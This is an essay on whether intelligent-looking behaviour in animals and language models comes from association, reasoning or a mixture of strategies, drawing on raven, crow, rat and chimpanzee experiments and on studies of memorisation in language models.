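# Mixed and graded competence as an alternative to choosing between rich and lean explanations

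## Rich and lean explanations of intelligent-looking behaviour

When an animal or an AI model solves a problem, the correct response alone does not show how it did so. It may have worked the problem out, or it may have learned from many earlier cases which response tends to succeed. A rich explanation attributes the response to an abstract or cognitive process, such as applying a rule or reasoning about causes. A lean explanation attributes it only to learned associations, similarity to past cases, or memory. Researchers in comparative psychology, the study of behaviour and mind across species, have argued over the choice between them since the nineteenth century, and researchers who test AI models now argue over it too.

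A dispute about ravens shows how the argument usually goes. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens on two tasks that wild ravens never face. In one, the bird dropped a stone into an apparatus to release food. In the other, it traded a token to a person for food. After this training, the experimenters moved to a different place, out of sight of the apparatus and the bartering partner, and offered the bird a tray with the stone or the token and three useless objects. Fifteen minutes after choosing, the bird could use what it had taken. The ravens took the stone on 50 of 56 trials and the token on 143 of 144, and they did about as well when the wait lasted 17 hours. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan for the future as flexibly as great apes do.

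Critics proposed a leaner explanation. The stone and the token had already earned the birds food, and the other objects never had, so a raven drawn only to things that had led to food before would have made the same choices without any thought of the future. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, wrote that the report "does not demonstrate planning in ravens". The raven researchers had already answered earlier criticism in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018).

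### How an association grows

In associative learning, links between events, or between events and responses, grow stronger or weaker with experience. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that regularly preceded food. Edward Thorndike's cats, shut in boxes with a hidden latch, escaped faster over repeated trials as the one action that worked gained strength over those that did not.

An old image of association is a footpath that every walker treads a little deeper. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* describes as dominant in much later research, works differently. In that model a link changes in proportion to an error, the gap between the outcome that came and the outcome that the link predicted:

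$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(R - V)$$

Here V is the strength of the link, R is the value of the reward, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the food is worth 10, the link starts at 0, and α is 0.2.

| Trial | Strength before | Error | Change | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 1.28 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 4.88 | 5.12 | 1.02 | 5.90 |
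| 5 | 5.90 | 4.10 | 0.82 | 6.72 |

The steps shrink as the prediction improves. After 35 trials the strength is 9.996, and there is almost nothing left to learn. The ravens had five training trials with the stone and 35 with the token. If no food comes on the sixth trial, the error is −6.72 and the strength falls to 5.38.

This simplest rule cannot explain the ravens' behaviour. Taking a stone from a tray brings no food for fifteen minutes, so the act never gains strength. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, addressed this problem by adding conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal that reliably precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. Animal trainers rely on this effect when they use a clicker to train a rabbit. Lind's model stores a second number, the value of each thing the animal perceives, and value passes backwards from food to apparatus to stone.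 With the numbers above, after five complete runs the apparatus is worth 6.72 and the stone is worth 2.63 and still rising.

Lind ran 500 simulated ravens through the published procedure. They chose the stone and the token over the useless objects. They also reproduced a result that had looked like strong evidence for planning. In two further experiments with real ravens, the tray also held a small piece of food. The ravens chose the stone or token over the food on about 73 per cent of trials when they had to wait fifteen minutes, but on every trial when they could use the object straight away. Kabadayi and Osvath argued that an object valued only for itself should attract a bird equally in both cases. The simulated ravens showed the same difference, because in the no-wait version each correct choice led directly to food. However, they did worse with the stone than the real ravens, and the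 version of the model without conditioned reinforcement failed completely, with its birds increasingly choosing the small piece of food.

So the choices fit both explanations. The dispute is also partly about the meaning of "flexible planning". Osvath and Kabadayi defined it as making decisions about a future that one cannot currently perceive, in a domain for which evolution has not prepared one. Lind pointed out that his model meets this definition, although it cannot simulate future events.

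### What an abstract strategy would add

A strategy here is a procedure for responding to a problem that yields its own predictions about which items are hard and which errors occur. A strategy is abstract if its success depends on the relation or rule in a problem rather than on the particular items involved. For example, "take the tool that fits the apparatus I am about to meet" is abstract because it works for stones, hooks, and a tool the animal first handled yesterday. An animal that instead takes the object that has earned the most food is not using an abstract strategy, since this works only while that object is also the one it needs.

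Rich and lean explanations usually predict the same behaviour on familiar problems, so success on those problems does little to show which is right. A transfer test uses new items after training to find out what the subject learned. If it learned only links to particular items, those links should either not help with new ones or mislead it. If it learned the relation between items, its success should carry over.

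Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), a team that included both "rich" and "lean" interpreters of earlier planning studies, designed a planning test for *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. They worried that if only one object on the tray had ever earned food, an animal could pass the earlier tests just by preferring valuable objects. Children under five who were shown a problem and then offered two high-value objects chose between them at chance, even though they remembered the problem.

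The crows therefore learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus: a stick for a tube, a stone for a platform, and a hook for a food dispenser. They then learned a sequence of events with the tube alone. They saw the tube baited, chose from five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that. In the test, the experimenters kept the sequence but replaced the tube with the platform or the dispenser. The stick had been rewarded most often in this situation but was now always the wrong choice. A crow that followed past reward would score 0 out of 10, and one that picked at random would average 2. The four crows scored 9, 7, 7 and 3.

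That rules out a simple preference for the most rewarded tool but, as Boeckle and colleagues concede, not association altogether. The crows had met every pairing of tool and apparatus in earlier training, so remembering the platform could have brought the stone to mind through a learned link, without anticipation. The researchers think this unlikely, given the delays, and propose a stronger control in which the experimenter removes or destroys the apparatus while the bird watches. A bird that is preparing for future use should then choose the piece of apple over the tool beside it.

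### Morgan's canon and the burden of proof

When two explanations fit the same behaviour, psychologists traditionally apply Morgan's canon, the principle that an action should not be attributed to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed it in 1894 in response to George Romanes, who in the 1880s had studied animal minds by imagining what he would do in the animal's situation. Psychologists generally rank association among the lowest faculties, so in practice the associative explanation stands until advocates of a richer one rule it out.

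Simplicity is not a clear reason to prefer the lower explanation when both fit the evidence equally well, because it can be hard to tell which is simpler. Lind's model needs two kinds of memory, a rule for updating each, and a further rule for choosing actions. It is not obvious that "the bird remembers the apparatus and picks the tool for it" is more complicated. Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer (2016) raise a related difficulty in *Reasoning Versus Association in Animal Cognition*. Psychologists now widely accept that association alone cannot account for human cognition, and the canon does not settle whether it is simpler to have one theory for people and a leaner one for other mammals, or a single richer theory for all of them.

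Another defence of lean explanations is that associative learning occurs throughout the animal kingdom, so it is a likely explanation for any given animal's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich's objection that this argument is circular. If researchers choose association whenever the evidence supports both explanations equally, association will look more common than it is. The number of past behaviours they attributed to it is then poor evidence that it explains a new one. Her objection does not apply where association has independent support, which is plentiful for conditioning in birds and mammals.

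Researchers often express the same default in statistical language by calling association the "null hypothesis". The term gives the associative explanation an authority it has not earned. In all eight of the ravens' first trials across the two tasks, the bird picked the one useful object out of four. The statistical null hypothesis is that the birds chose at random. If the eight choices were independent, the probability of this result under that hypothesis is (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536, so a researcher can safely reject it. The null's privileged position makes sense here because it assigns an exact probability to every possible outcome, and rejecting it only when the outcome would be very improbable limits how often researchers announce effects that do not exist.

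The hypothesis that the ravens learned by association assigns no probability to any result until someone fixes a learning rate, a value for the food, and the starting strength of each link. Lind had to assume these figures, and he says that not knowing the animals' starting values makes exact comparison difficult. Association, like planning, is a substantive hypothesis about a mechanism, so failing to rule it out is no reason to believe it. Rejecting chance doesn't favour planning over association, since both predict that the birds will choose well. Someone who prefers the associative account has to give reasons, for instance that it made the more precise prediction in advance. Beckers and colleagues recommend starting with no presumption for either class of theory and looking for experiments for which the two predict different results. This is harder than it sounds, as they admit, since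 most authors in the long stalemate presumably believed that their own experiment was decisive.

### Memorising or reasoning

Disputes about language models have taken the same form. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The texts it learned from are its training data. Training adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, which hold whatever it retained from those texts. Its context is the text it is currently working on, including the user's question and what the model has written so far. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer.

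Language models score very well on tests of mathematics, programming, law and medicine. According to *MemoReason* (2026), which introduces test problems designed to detect memorised answers, how far those scores reflect abstract reasoning, pattern matching or memorised facts "remains an open question". *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes the choice as between computation that generalises and retrieval of memorised patterns. Its evidence for retrieval includes a finding by Berglund and colleagues that models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" frequently fail to infer that B is A. Someone who understood the relation would not need to learn the second statement separately.

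*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) notes that models sometimes answer a mathematics question correctly with no chain of thought. The model may have worked out the answer internally, or it may have seen the question in training and recalled the answer. Editing the question serves as a counterpart to the transfer test, because the two explanations predict different responses. Suppose the original question is how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8. If the 8 is changed to a 9, a model that recalls the old answer still gives 96, while a model that calculates gives 108. Rewording the question without changing its meaning may cause the recalling model to answer incorrectly, but it should not affect the calculating model.

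Animal researchers have a large advantage in this work because they can count the training trials. People outside the company that built a large language model usually don't know what was in its training data, so they can't be sure that a "new" problem is new. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) identifies this as a central reason why findings diverge. Most studies avoid the problem by training small models on known data, but it is unclear how well the results apply to large ones. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell urges AI researchers to borrow experimental methods from the study of babies and animals. They would be wise to do so without also adopting the habit of assigning one side the burden of proof.

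Choosing between a rich and a lean explanation can also be a mistake, as the crows' scores illustrate. Two birds chose correctly on 7 trials out of 10, which is far too many for a bird that simply follows past reward but three short of flawless planning. Such a bird might have anticipated the apparatus on some trials and fallen back on a favourite tool on others, or it might have used a single real but unreliable ability throughout. The same two explanations could apply to a language model that solves most of the edited questions, but fewer than it solved in their original form. The question "Did it reason or did it associate?" leaves out both possibilities. The right answer may be "some of each" or "to a degree". What evidence could tell those two apart?

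## Whether associative and cognitive explanations exclude each other

Looking for an animal that reasons on some trials and associates on others makes sense only if both explanations can be true of the same animal. Comparative psychologists usually proceed as if they cannot, and follow Morgan's canon by rejecting a cognitive explanation whenever an associative one fits. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, calls this Standard Practice. Critics have at least four arguments against the assumption behind it and often fail to distinguish them, although only one of the four gives a direct reason to think that a single animal uses two strategies.

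### Models that meet both sets of criteria

According to the overlap argument, the same thing can be both associative and cognitive if psychologists' usual criteria for each are sound. Psychologists generally count a model as associative if it consists of links between events that occurred close together, and they count a behaviour as cognitive if it passes certain tests of flexibility. Several recent models start with only such links and pass these tests.

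Backward blocking shows how the overlap came about. Suppose food follows a light and a tone presented together, and later follows the light alone. A person would conclude that the light had signalled the food all along, and would expect food less after the tone. Animals also respond less to the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this effect because it changes only the links of cues present on the trial, and the tone is absent when the light comes on alone. Researchers therefore took backward blocking as a sign of reasoning about causes.

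Associative theorists then adjusted their models to use the fact that the light and the tone had once occurred together. Their opponents responded with a harder version of the test. Light and tone together bring food, tone and buzzer together bring food, and the buzzer alone brings nothing. An animal could infer that the buzzer has no effect, so the tone must bring the food and the light may add nothing. The light and the buzzer have never appeared together, so a link between them could not explain this inference.

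The extended comparator hypothesis, which Denniston and colleagues published in 2001, reproduces even this result. The animal in their model learns only links, but its response to the light depends on a comparison, made at the moment of responding, between the light's link with food and what the tone previously paired with the light predicts. Whatever the buzzer predicts reduces the tone's effect on this comparison. Once the buzzer's link with food has faded, the tone has more effect, so the animal responds less to the light.

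Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, who reviewed research on causal cognition in 2007, could not classify this model as either associative or cognitive. As Buckner recounts in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, they found its links thoroughly traditional, but its comparisons were the kind of structured processing that associationists had always avoided. They think the evidence on animals fits neither traditional association nor human-style inference. They still see an important difference between humans and other animals, because they think only humans can reason about causes they cannot perceive.

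A defender of the old contrast between associative and cognitive explanations can reasonably reply that the overlap argument concerns models rather than the animals themselves. Two psychologists once wrote the Rescorla–Wagner model as a set of logical rules in the programming language Prolog, and it made the same predictions as before. Nobody took this as evidence about how rats learn. The process inside the animal could still be either associative or cognitive, however people write the model.

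Buckner accepts this distinction and puts it to use against a gloomy piece of reasoning that he finds behind much of the dispute:

1. Cognitive and associative explanations exclude each other.
2. Associative models will probably explain all behaviour in the end.
3. If cognition does not explain behaviour, it does not exist.
4. So cognition probably does not exist.

The first premise concerns processes in the animal, but the second is plausible only if it concerns models. "Associative" therefore changes its meaning between them, and the conclusion does not follow. Buckner would like to keep the view that associative and cognitive processes exclude each other, but he concedes that nobody yet has criteria for telling them apart. In later work he proposes eight kinds of flexibility that tend to occur together in cognitive processes. A process can count as cognitive without having all eight, but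 one or two are not enough. This would make the distinction usable, but would leave some processes between the two kinds.

### One process under two descriptions

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a device that handles information: what it computes and why, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. His example was a cash register, which adds prices. It may add them digit by digit, carrying from right to left, and it may do that with cogs or with transistors. Explaining the total by arithmetic doesn't rule out explaining it by cogs, because the two explanations are at different levels.

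According to the levels argument, an associative model of animal behaviour specifies which mental state follows which, and how readily. Several processes, including inference, could produce the same order, so a good fit between the model and the behaviour does not rule out inference.

Dacey (2016), in *Rethinking associations in psychology*, calls association "a highly abstract filler term" that stands in for some causal relation between mental states without specifying what it is. If thunder makes someone think of lightning, the associative description gives the order of the two thoughts, but not whether a bare link, a memory of a storm or some knowledge of physics connected them. Dacey (2019), in *Association and the Mechanisms of Priming*, applies this idea to priming, in which one word speeds up recognition of a related one. He argues that the processes responsible are not associative,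 although associative models are partly right about how they behave. Others treat associative models as descriptions of neurons, at a lower level than cognitive models. On either view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, both sorts of model could apply to one process.

A small calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a waiter keeps an estimate of his average tip in a notebook. After each customer he takes four-fifths of the old estimate and adds one-fifth of the new tip. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with α set to 0.2:

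$$0.8V + 0.2R = V + 0.2\,(R - V)$$

A waiter might deliberately do a calculation after each tip and write down the result. If he starts from zero and every tip is 10, his entries could match, trial for trial, the strengths of a link that grows with reward. *Simple minds* (Heyes, 2012), a defence of associative learning, treats a decision as associative when activity in the relevant brain areas tracks behaviour and fits a prediction-error model better than rival models. The waiter's brain activity could meet both conditions even though he is doing arithmetic on purpose.

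Dacey's proposal may reconcile associative and cognitive explanations only by defining "association" too broadly. If the word covers every way in which one thought can lead to another, calling a process associative gives no information about how it works. Two centuries ago, Thomas Brown similarly held that an association is the sequence of thoughts itself and not a link that explains it. Philosophers such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the word more narrowly, calling a transition associative if one state activates the next directly, with no rule or other mental process in between. In this sense, calling a transition associative is a claim about its mechanism, and it rules out that the same transition is an inference.

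Dacey can accept all this. The narrow claim may be true of some transitions, but it needs separate evidence, which a well-fitting associative model does not provide. There is still a real difference between the mechanisms, and researchers still have to establish which one is present.

### Two systems in one animal

According to the third argument, associative and cognitive explanations do differ, but both can apply to the same animal. Some of an animal's responses depend on what it currently wants, and others do not. Brain damage can remove either kind of response and spare the other. So the animal has two systems, and an explanation that is right for one response may be wrong for another.

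The best evidence comes from a test called outcome devaluation, which Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away, lets the rat eat some pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The experimenter repeats this until the rat refuses the pellets. Other rats get the same pellets and injections at separate times, so they still like the food. Then the lever returns, but pressing it yields nothing, so the rat can't learn during the test that the lever delivers something unpleasant.

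Once pellets have become repellent, a rat that presses a lever in order to get them should press less from the start. If the sight of the lever simply triggers pressing, through a link that past rewards have strengthened, the rat should press as much as ever, because nothing has weakened the link. Christopher Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981 that the rats pressed less. The rats had combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing gives pellets and that pellets are now repellent. Dickinson calls such behaviour goal-directed action.

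Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, as before. Rats that had earned 500 pellets pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Longer practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit, a response that no longer depends on the value of its outcome.

Adams compared different rats, so his result alone does not show that one animal has both systems. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau provided that evidence in 2003. They gave each rat long training on one lever and short training on another, with a different food for each. After eating their fill of the food a lever earned, healthy rats pressed that lever less if their training on it had been short, but not if it had been long. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the frontal cortex behaved habitually on both levers, while rats with damage to the neighbouring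 infralimbic area remained goal-directed on both.

The devaluation experiments do not necessarily show that rats reason as well as associate. A sceptic can build the goal-directed response from two links, one from pressing to pellets and another from pellets to illness. In that case the rat has two associative systems of different design. Buckner makes a related point about theories that divide the human mind into an intuitive system and a reflective one. Psychologists often call the intuitive system "associative", but it would pass the usual animal tests for cognition. The experiments establish that rats have two strategies with different predictions, but not whether either one deserves a rich explanation.

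Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond raised a more radical objection in 2009, when they argued that human associative learning is itself propositional. A proposition, such as "the tone signals food", can be true or false, whereas a bare link between tone and food is neither. They argued that people learn that two events go together by forming beliefs about how the events are related, which takes effort and attention, and that there is little evidence for a separate mechanism that forms links. They point out that a demanding second task impairs such learning, which should not happen if links form automatically. On this view there is only one system of learning, and a habit might be an old conclusion that a person recalls without rechecking it.

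Associative and cognitive explanations need not exclude each other, because "associative learning" sometimes names only an effect, a change in behaviour that results from events occurring together, whatever its cause. If reasoning produces the effect, then a psychologist who has shown associative learning has not shown an absence of reasoning. *Associative learning as higher-order cognition* (2018) makes the same argument from the propositional side, and treats associative learning and higher-order cognition as not necessarily exclusive.

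Heyes replies with results that reasoning does not easily explain. People show blocking in fast tasks where they are not trying to learn anything, and the order of trials affects them in ways it should not if they were reasoning about events stored in memory. She adds that most enthusiasts for associative learning already accept that people also make inferences. It is even harder for a one-system theory to explain why two brain injuries in rats push behaviour in opposite directions.

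The case for coexistence is strong in rats but weaker in people than textbooks suggest. People surely have habits, but researchers have found them surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five attempts to create habits through overtraining, all of which failed. Many researchers instead use a two-step decision task to look for the division between habitual and goal-directed behavior, but its results allow other interpretations.

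### Ruling out one associative model

An animal's success in an experiment refutes at most the associative models that predicted it would fail. Researchers can always build another associative model, and reasoning is not the only alternative to association. Refuting one associative model therefore does not establish that the animal reasoned, nor does building a new one afterwards establish that it relied on association. Daniel Hanus called the contest between the two explanations a possible "strawman battle" in the title of a 2016 article on causal reasoning in animals.

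The five-item test of transitive inference has had this problem. Transitive inference is the step from "B beats C" and "C beats D" to "B beats D". In training, an animal chooses between neighbouring items. A earns food when it appears with B, B when it appears with C, and so on up to D with E. The animal is then tested with B and D, which it has never seen together. Each has earned food on half its appearances, so reward alone should not favour either.

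Pigeons, rats and several species of monkey choose B over D. In 1991 von Fersen and colleagues proposed that animals could do this without inference, because an item can gain value from the items it is paired with. For example, suppose A has a value of 1, and B, C and D each have a value of 0.5. If each item also gains a fifth of the value of the neighbour that beats it, B gains 0.2 from A, while D gains only 0.1 from C. B's value is then 0.7 and D's is 0.6, so an animal that picks the item with the higher value will choose B.

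Buckner says that tests like the B–D choice come "unmoored". Researchers designed this test to separate a specific associative model from a specific cognitive one. Once someone has modified the associative model so that it passes, passing no longer has the same significance, but it is a mistake to conclude that the animal must have used association. The modified model needs support from other evidence, such as how well it fits response times or predicts the effects of brain damage.

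Halina (2022), in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, extends the argument with an experiment on rooks by Amanda Seed and colleagues. They gave the birds a clear tube with food inside, a trap on one side and, on the other, a similar-looking decoy that did not retain the food. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the trap, and all seven still succeeded when the experimenters swapped in a different decoy. But they might only have learned to avoid the black disc at the bottom of the working trap. So Seed's team built two more tubes without that trap, in which no single visual cue led to success on both. Only one of the seven, Guillem, solved both tubes, which tentatively suggested that he understood the hidden causes.

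Halina thinks that a powerful form of associative learning could also explain Guillem's behaviour. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's theory of unlimited associative learning applies to animals that can link new combinations of events, bridge delays and build new links on old ones. Almost all vertebrates may qualify. In the version Halina discusses, such an animal has a predictive model of its surroundings and revises it when predictions fail. A rook spends years handling objects and never sees one solid thing pass through another, whereas the colours of barriers vary. It should therefore learn about solidity more readily than about colour, and apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar tube.

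This proposal has two weak points. A model that represents hidden causes looks much like causal reasoning, so the overlap problem returns. The proposal also makes the six failures puzzling, as Halina admits, because a rook with so much experience of solid objects ought to do well. She mentions the artificiality of the task as a possible reason. The proposal has little support so far, since it fits one bird and needs a further explanation for the other six.

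Her conclusion does not depend on the theory being true. She wants researchers to consider more than two hypotheses, including a hybrid of association and causal reasoning or an ability with several separate dimensions, rather than spend the next decade trying to reject unlimited associative learning. She also wants them to study errors and limits as well as successes.

Heyes offers the best defence of pitting the explanations against each other. She agrees that association should not be the default explanation, but complains of "association-blindness", the habit of never considering it. Her example is an experiment by Victoria Horner and colleagues in which chimpanzees chose between two kinds of token. One brought a slice of banana to the chooser alone, and the other brought a slice each to the chooser and a partner next door. The chimpanzees favoured the second kind, which Horner's team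 took as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

The slices came wrapped in noisy paper, so a chimpanzee heard rustling just before she ate. The sound itself should therefore become rewarding, as the clicker does for a trained rabbit. The generous token produced two lots of rustling and the selfish token only one. The choosers showed no preference without a partner present, which fits this explanation as well as it fits concern for others.

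Heyes then shows how to tell the two explanations apart. If chimpanzees care about their partners, they should probably be more generous to relatives and friends. If they like the noise, the partner's identity should not matter. Horner's team had already looked for effects of kinship and friendship and found none, which favours the noise explanation, although Heyes warns that the measure may have been too coarse. She proposes a further test in which rustling comes from the partner's cage but the chooser can see that the partner gets nothing. The preference should persist if it depends on the noise and disappear if it depends on the partner's needs.

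Heyes is right that detailed hypotheses make elimination informative. Her experiment would refute a particular associative or rich hypothesis, which is all any experiment can do. It could also produce a result that neither side predicted. A chimpanzee who likes the noise and also cares about her neighbour should still show the preference, but more weakly. Researchers who expect the preference either to persist unchanged or to disappear would be tempted to attribute this result to random variation.

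### Whether language models only associate

In *How LLMs Might Think*, the philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association and never by inference. They base this on what it takes to change the tendency of one thought to lead to another. They do not rely on the fact that a neural network consists of weighted links, since such a network might still carry out inferences.

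Their criterion comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will feel sick at the smell of it. Telling him that the dish contained poison, and that the fish was not to blame, will not help. According to the entry, only two things change an association. Extinction weakens it by presenting one of the paired events repeatedly without the other. Counterconditioning attaches the opposite value to it, as when a dog gets a shock for leaving the yard. An inference, by contrast, should give way to a good reason. The argument has two premises:

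1. If a transition between mental states yields directly only to extinction or counterconditioning, and not to reasons, it is probably associative.
2. The transitions in language models yield directly only to extinction or counterconditioning, and not to reasons.

To support the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues describe how people change a model's behavior. More training on text works like extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will lose the tendency after training on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning, because a low score discourages an output. Developers can also adjust a setting called temperature, which makes word choice more or less random. But this affects everything at once and, like an electrode in the brain, does not directly change one particular transition.

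The method of training does not determine the kind of process it produces. A teacher can drill a child in long division and reward correct answers with gold stars, and the child ends up following a rule. Comparing a model's training to conditioning therefore favors an associative explanation over a cognitive one only if training is the only way to change the model's answers, and users change them all the time by telling the model something.

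Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model will complete 4 with 9, having picked up the pattern from the prompt alone. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and that it does not look much like associative learning, but they answer that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. They argue that a thinker can act on a reason only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, so a message cannot give the model a new belief to act on.

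That answer conflicts with the definition of thoughts they start from, which includes momentary judgements as well as standing beliefs. The network's weights do not change during a conversation, but its activity does, and a momentary judgement could consist in that activity. People with severe amnesia cannot store new facts for long, yet they can change their minds when someone gives them a reason, and nobody concludes from their memory loss that their thinking is only associative.

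Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a message might work by directing the model's attention in a rational way. They conclude that we could not tell whether it does without already knowing whether the model makes inferences, and that conversation at best leaves the evidence unchanged. But the second premise requires that reasons do not change these transitions. If nobody can tell whether a message acts as a reason, that premise is unsupported, and so is the conclusion.

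A model that changes its answer after reading "Baltimore is in Maryland, not Texas" may not have inferred anything, because the sentence might merely make the word "Maryland" more active. A fairer test would also use "Baltimore is in Texas, not Maryland", which contains the same words. A process that registers only which words are present should respond to both sentences alike. If the answers match the given statement each time, the process must at least be sensitive to word order.

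The criterion is also narrower than the conclusion requires, because it applies to one transition at a time, whereas the second premise covers all of a model's transitions together. A model might abandon one answer as soon as a user corrects it, but keep returning to another that training has repeatedly reinforced, despite being corrected. By the lutefisk standard, the second answer would look associative and the first would not.

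### What a claim of mixture needs

The overlap and levels arguments show only that one process can be correctly called both associative and cognitive. Both arguments could be sound even if an animal used a single process on every trial. They also make it harder to claim that an animal uses a mixture of the two. A cash register does arithmetic by turning cogs, so it can't use arithmetic for some sales and cogs for others. Likewise, if "associative" and "cognitive" describe the same process, a crow can't use one on some trials and the other on the rest.

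The argument from failed elimination gives a reason to consider more than two hypotheses, including a mixture, but it provides no evidence that any animal combines associative and cognitive processes. That evidence comes from Killcross and Coutureau's experiment with rats and two levers. They could show two systems in one animal because the systems should produce different responses when the food loses its value. They did not first need to settle which system was "cognitive".

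Anyone who proposes a mixture should likewise name two procedures and a case in which they produce different responses. Even a propositional theorist can accept this. Looking up an old conclusion and working out a new one may both involve propositions, but only a rat that works out a new one will refrain from pressing the lever.

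## What it is for a subject to mix strategies

Killcross and Coutureau's rats worked one lever out of habit and the other for the food it brought. Children learning to add use even more methods. A six-year-old adding 3 and 9 may remember the answer, count up from 9, break the sum into easier ones, or guess, and the psychologist Robert Siegler reported that children use these methods in combination. Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007) cite his work in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* because they think animals, too, can solve a single laboratory task in several ways.

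### The chance of a response

Suppose a child remembers the answer to 3 + 9 on 60 per cent of occasions and is then right 95 per cent of the time. On another 30 per cent she counts, and is right 90 per cent of the time. On the remaining 10 per cent she guesses, and is right one time in ten. Her overall chance of a correct answer is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.85$$

A mixture is behaviour that comes from two or more strategies, each of which governs some subjects, items, conditions or trials. The general formula has the same form as the child's sum:

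$$P(r \mid i) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid i)\,P(r \mid s, i)$$

Here i is an item, r is a response to it, and s runs over the strategies. P(s | i), the weight of strategy s, is the chance that the subject uses s on item i. The weights for an item add up to 1. P(r | s, i) is the chance that the subject gives response r to item i when using s.

The formula can fit any behaviour, given a suitable set of strategies. If a crow takes the left-hand tool on 70 per cent of trials, for example, a mixture of "always go left" with a weight of 0.7 and "always go right" with a weight of 0.3 fits perfectly. We therefore learn something about the crow from the formula only if each strategy has its own predictions and researchers fix them before estimating the weights.

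### Four places to find a mixture

The weights can vary in several ways, and each needs different evidence.

In a mixture across individuals, one child always counts and another always remembers the answer, so the mixture exists only in the class. In a mixture across items, one child remembers the answer to 5 + 5 but counts for 3 + 9. In a mixture across conditions, she counts when she has time, but when her teacher hurries her she says the first number that comes to mind. In a mixture across repeated trials, she counts for 3 + 9 on Monday and remembers the answer on Tuesday, although nothing relevant has changed. This last mixture is the only one that requires a strategy's weight to be strictly between 0 and 1 for one child, one item and one condition.

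It is hard to be sure that nothing relevant has changed. She may have been tired on Tuesday, or have just done 9 + 3. She may seem to mix strategies across trials when her choice of strategy depends on conditions that nobody recorded.

A group average doesn't show whether each subject mixes strategies or different subjects use different ones. If half the children in a class always count and half always remember the answer, the class counts half the time overall, just as it would if every child alternated between the two. Learning curves averaged over many subjects can mislead for the same reason.

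### Blends

In a blend, two or more strategies contribute to a single response. Suppose an estate agent is valuing a house. Her rule of a fixed price per square metre gives 300,000, but she remembers that a similar house nearby sold for 400,000. If she uses the rule on some days and her memory on others, she will say 300,000 or 400,000. If she blends them, she may say 350,000 every time. Her average valuation could be the same either way, but only blending gives valuations that neither strategy would produce alone.

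Blends are harder to recognise when there are only two possible responses, as in most animal experiments. A birdwatcher, for example, might have to call a distant bird a hawk or a falcon. A rule about wing shape would lead her to say "hawk" 70 per cent of the time for this bird, and so would the bird's resemblance to others she remembers. Any mixture of the two strategies also gives 70 per cent, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers averaged. If she instead adds up the evidence from both before answering, the two odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, and she says "hawk" about 84 per cent of the time. A score outside the range of the separate strategies therefore rules out a mixture of them, but a blend can also produce a score inside that range.

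People often classify things by a few features that serve as a rule, but sometimes they put a new thing in a category because it reminds them of something very similar, as *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* describes. Hannah and Brooks (2009), in *Featuring familiarity*, found people switching from one to the other. Their trained participants sometimes misclassified a new item because it had a familiar-looking but misleading feature. An experimenter then pointed to the features that fitted the rule, and the participants described them and classified the item again. Those who relied on abstract features usually reversed their answer. They apparently had the knowledge they needed all along, but had first answered by familiarity. A choice between categories can't show whether the rule also influenced that first answer, as it would in a blend.

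### What 70 per cent can mean

Partial transfer is performance on new items that is above chance but below performance on trained ones. In an example from Katz and colleagues, an animal is right on 90 per cent of trained items and 70 per cent of new ones, where chance is 50 per cent. They ask whether the abstract concept controls the animal's responses part of the time and something else controls the rest, or whether one process could produce all of them. They say the result is unclear, and simple arithmetic supports this.

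| What the animals do with new items | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Apply the rule to half the items and guess on the rest | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| Apply the rule to three-quarters and follow a misleading learned link on the rest | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 |
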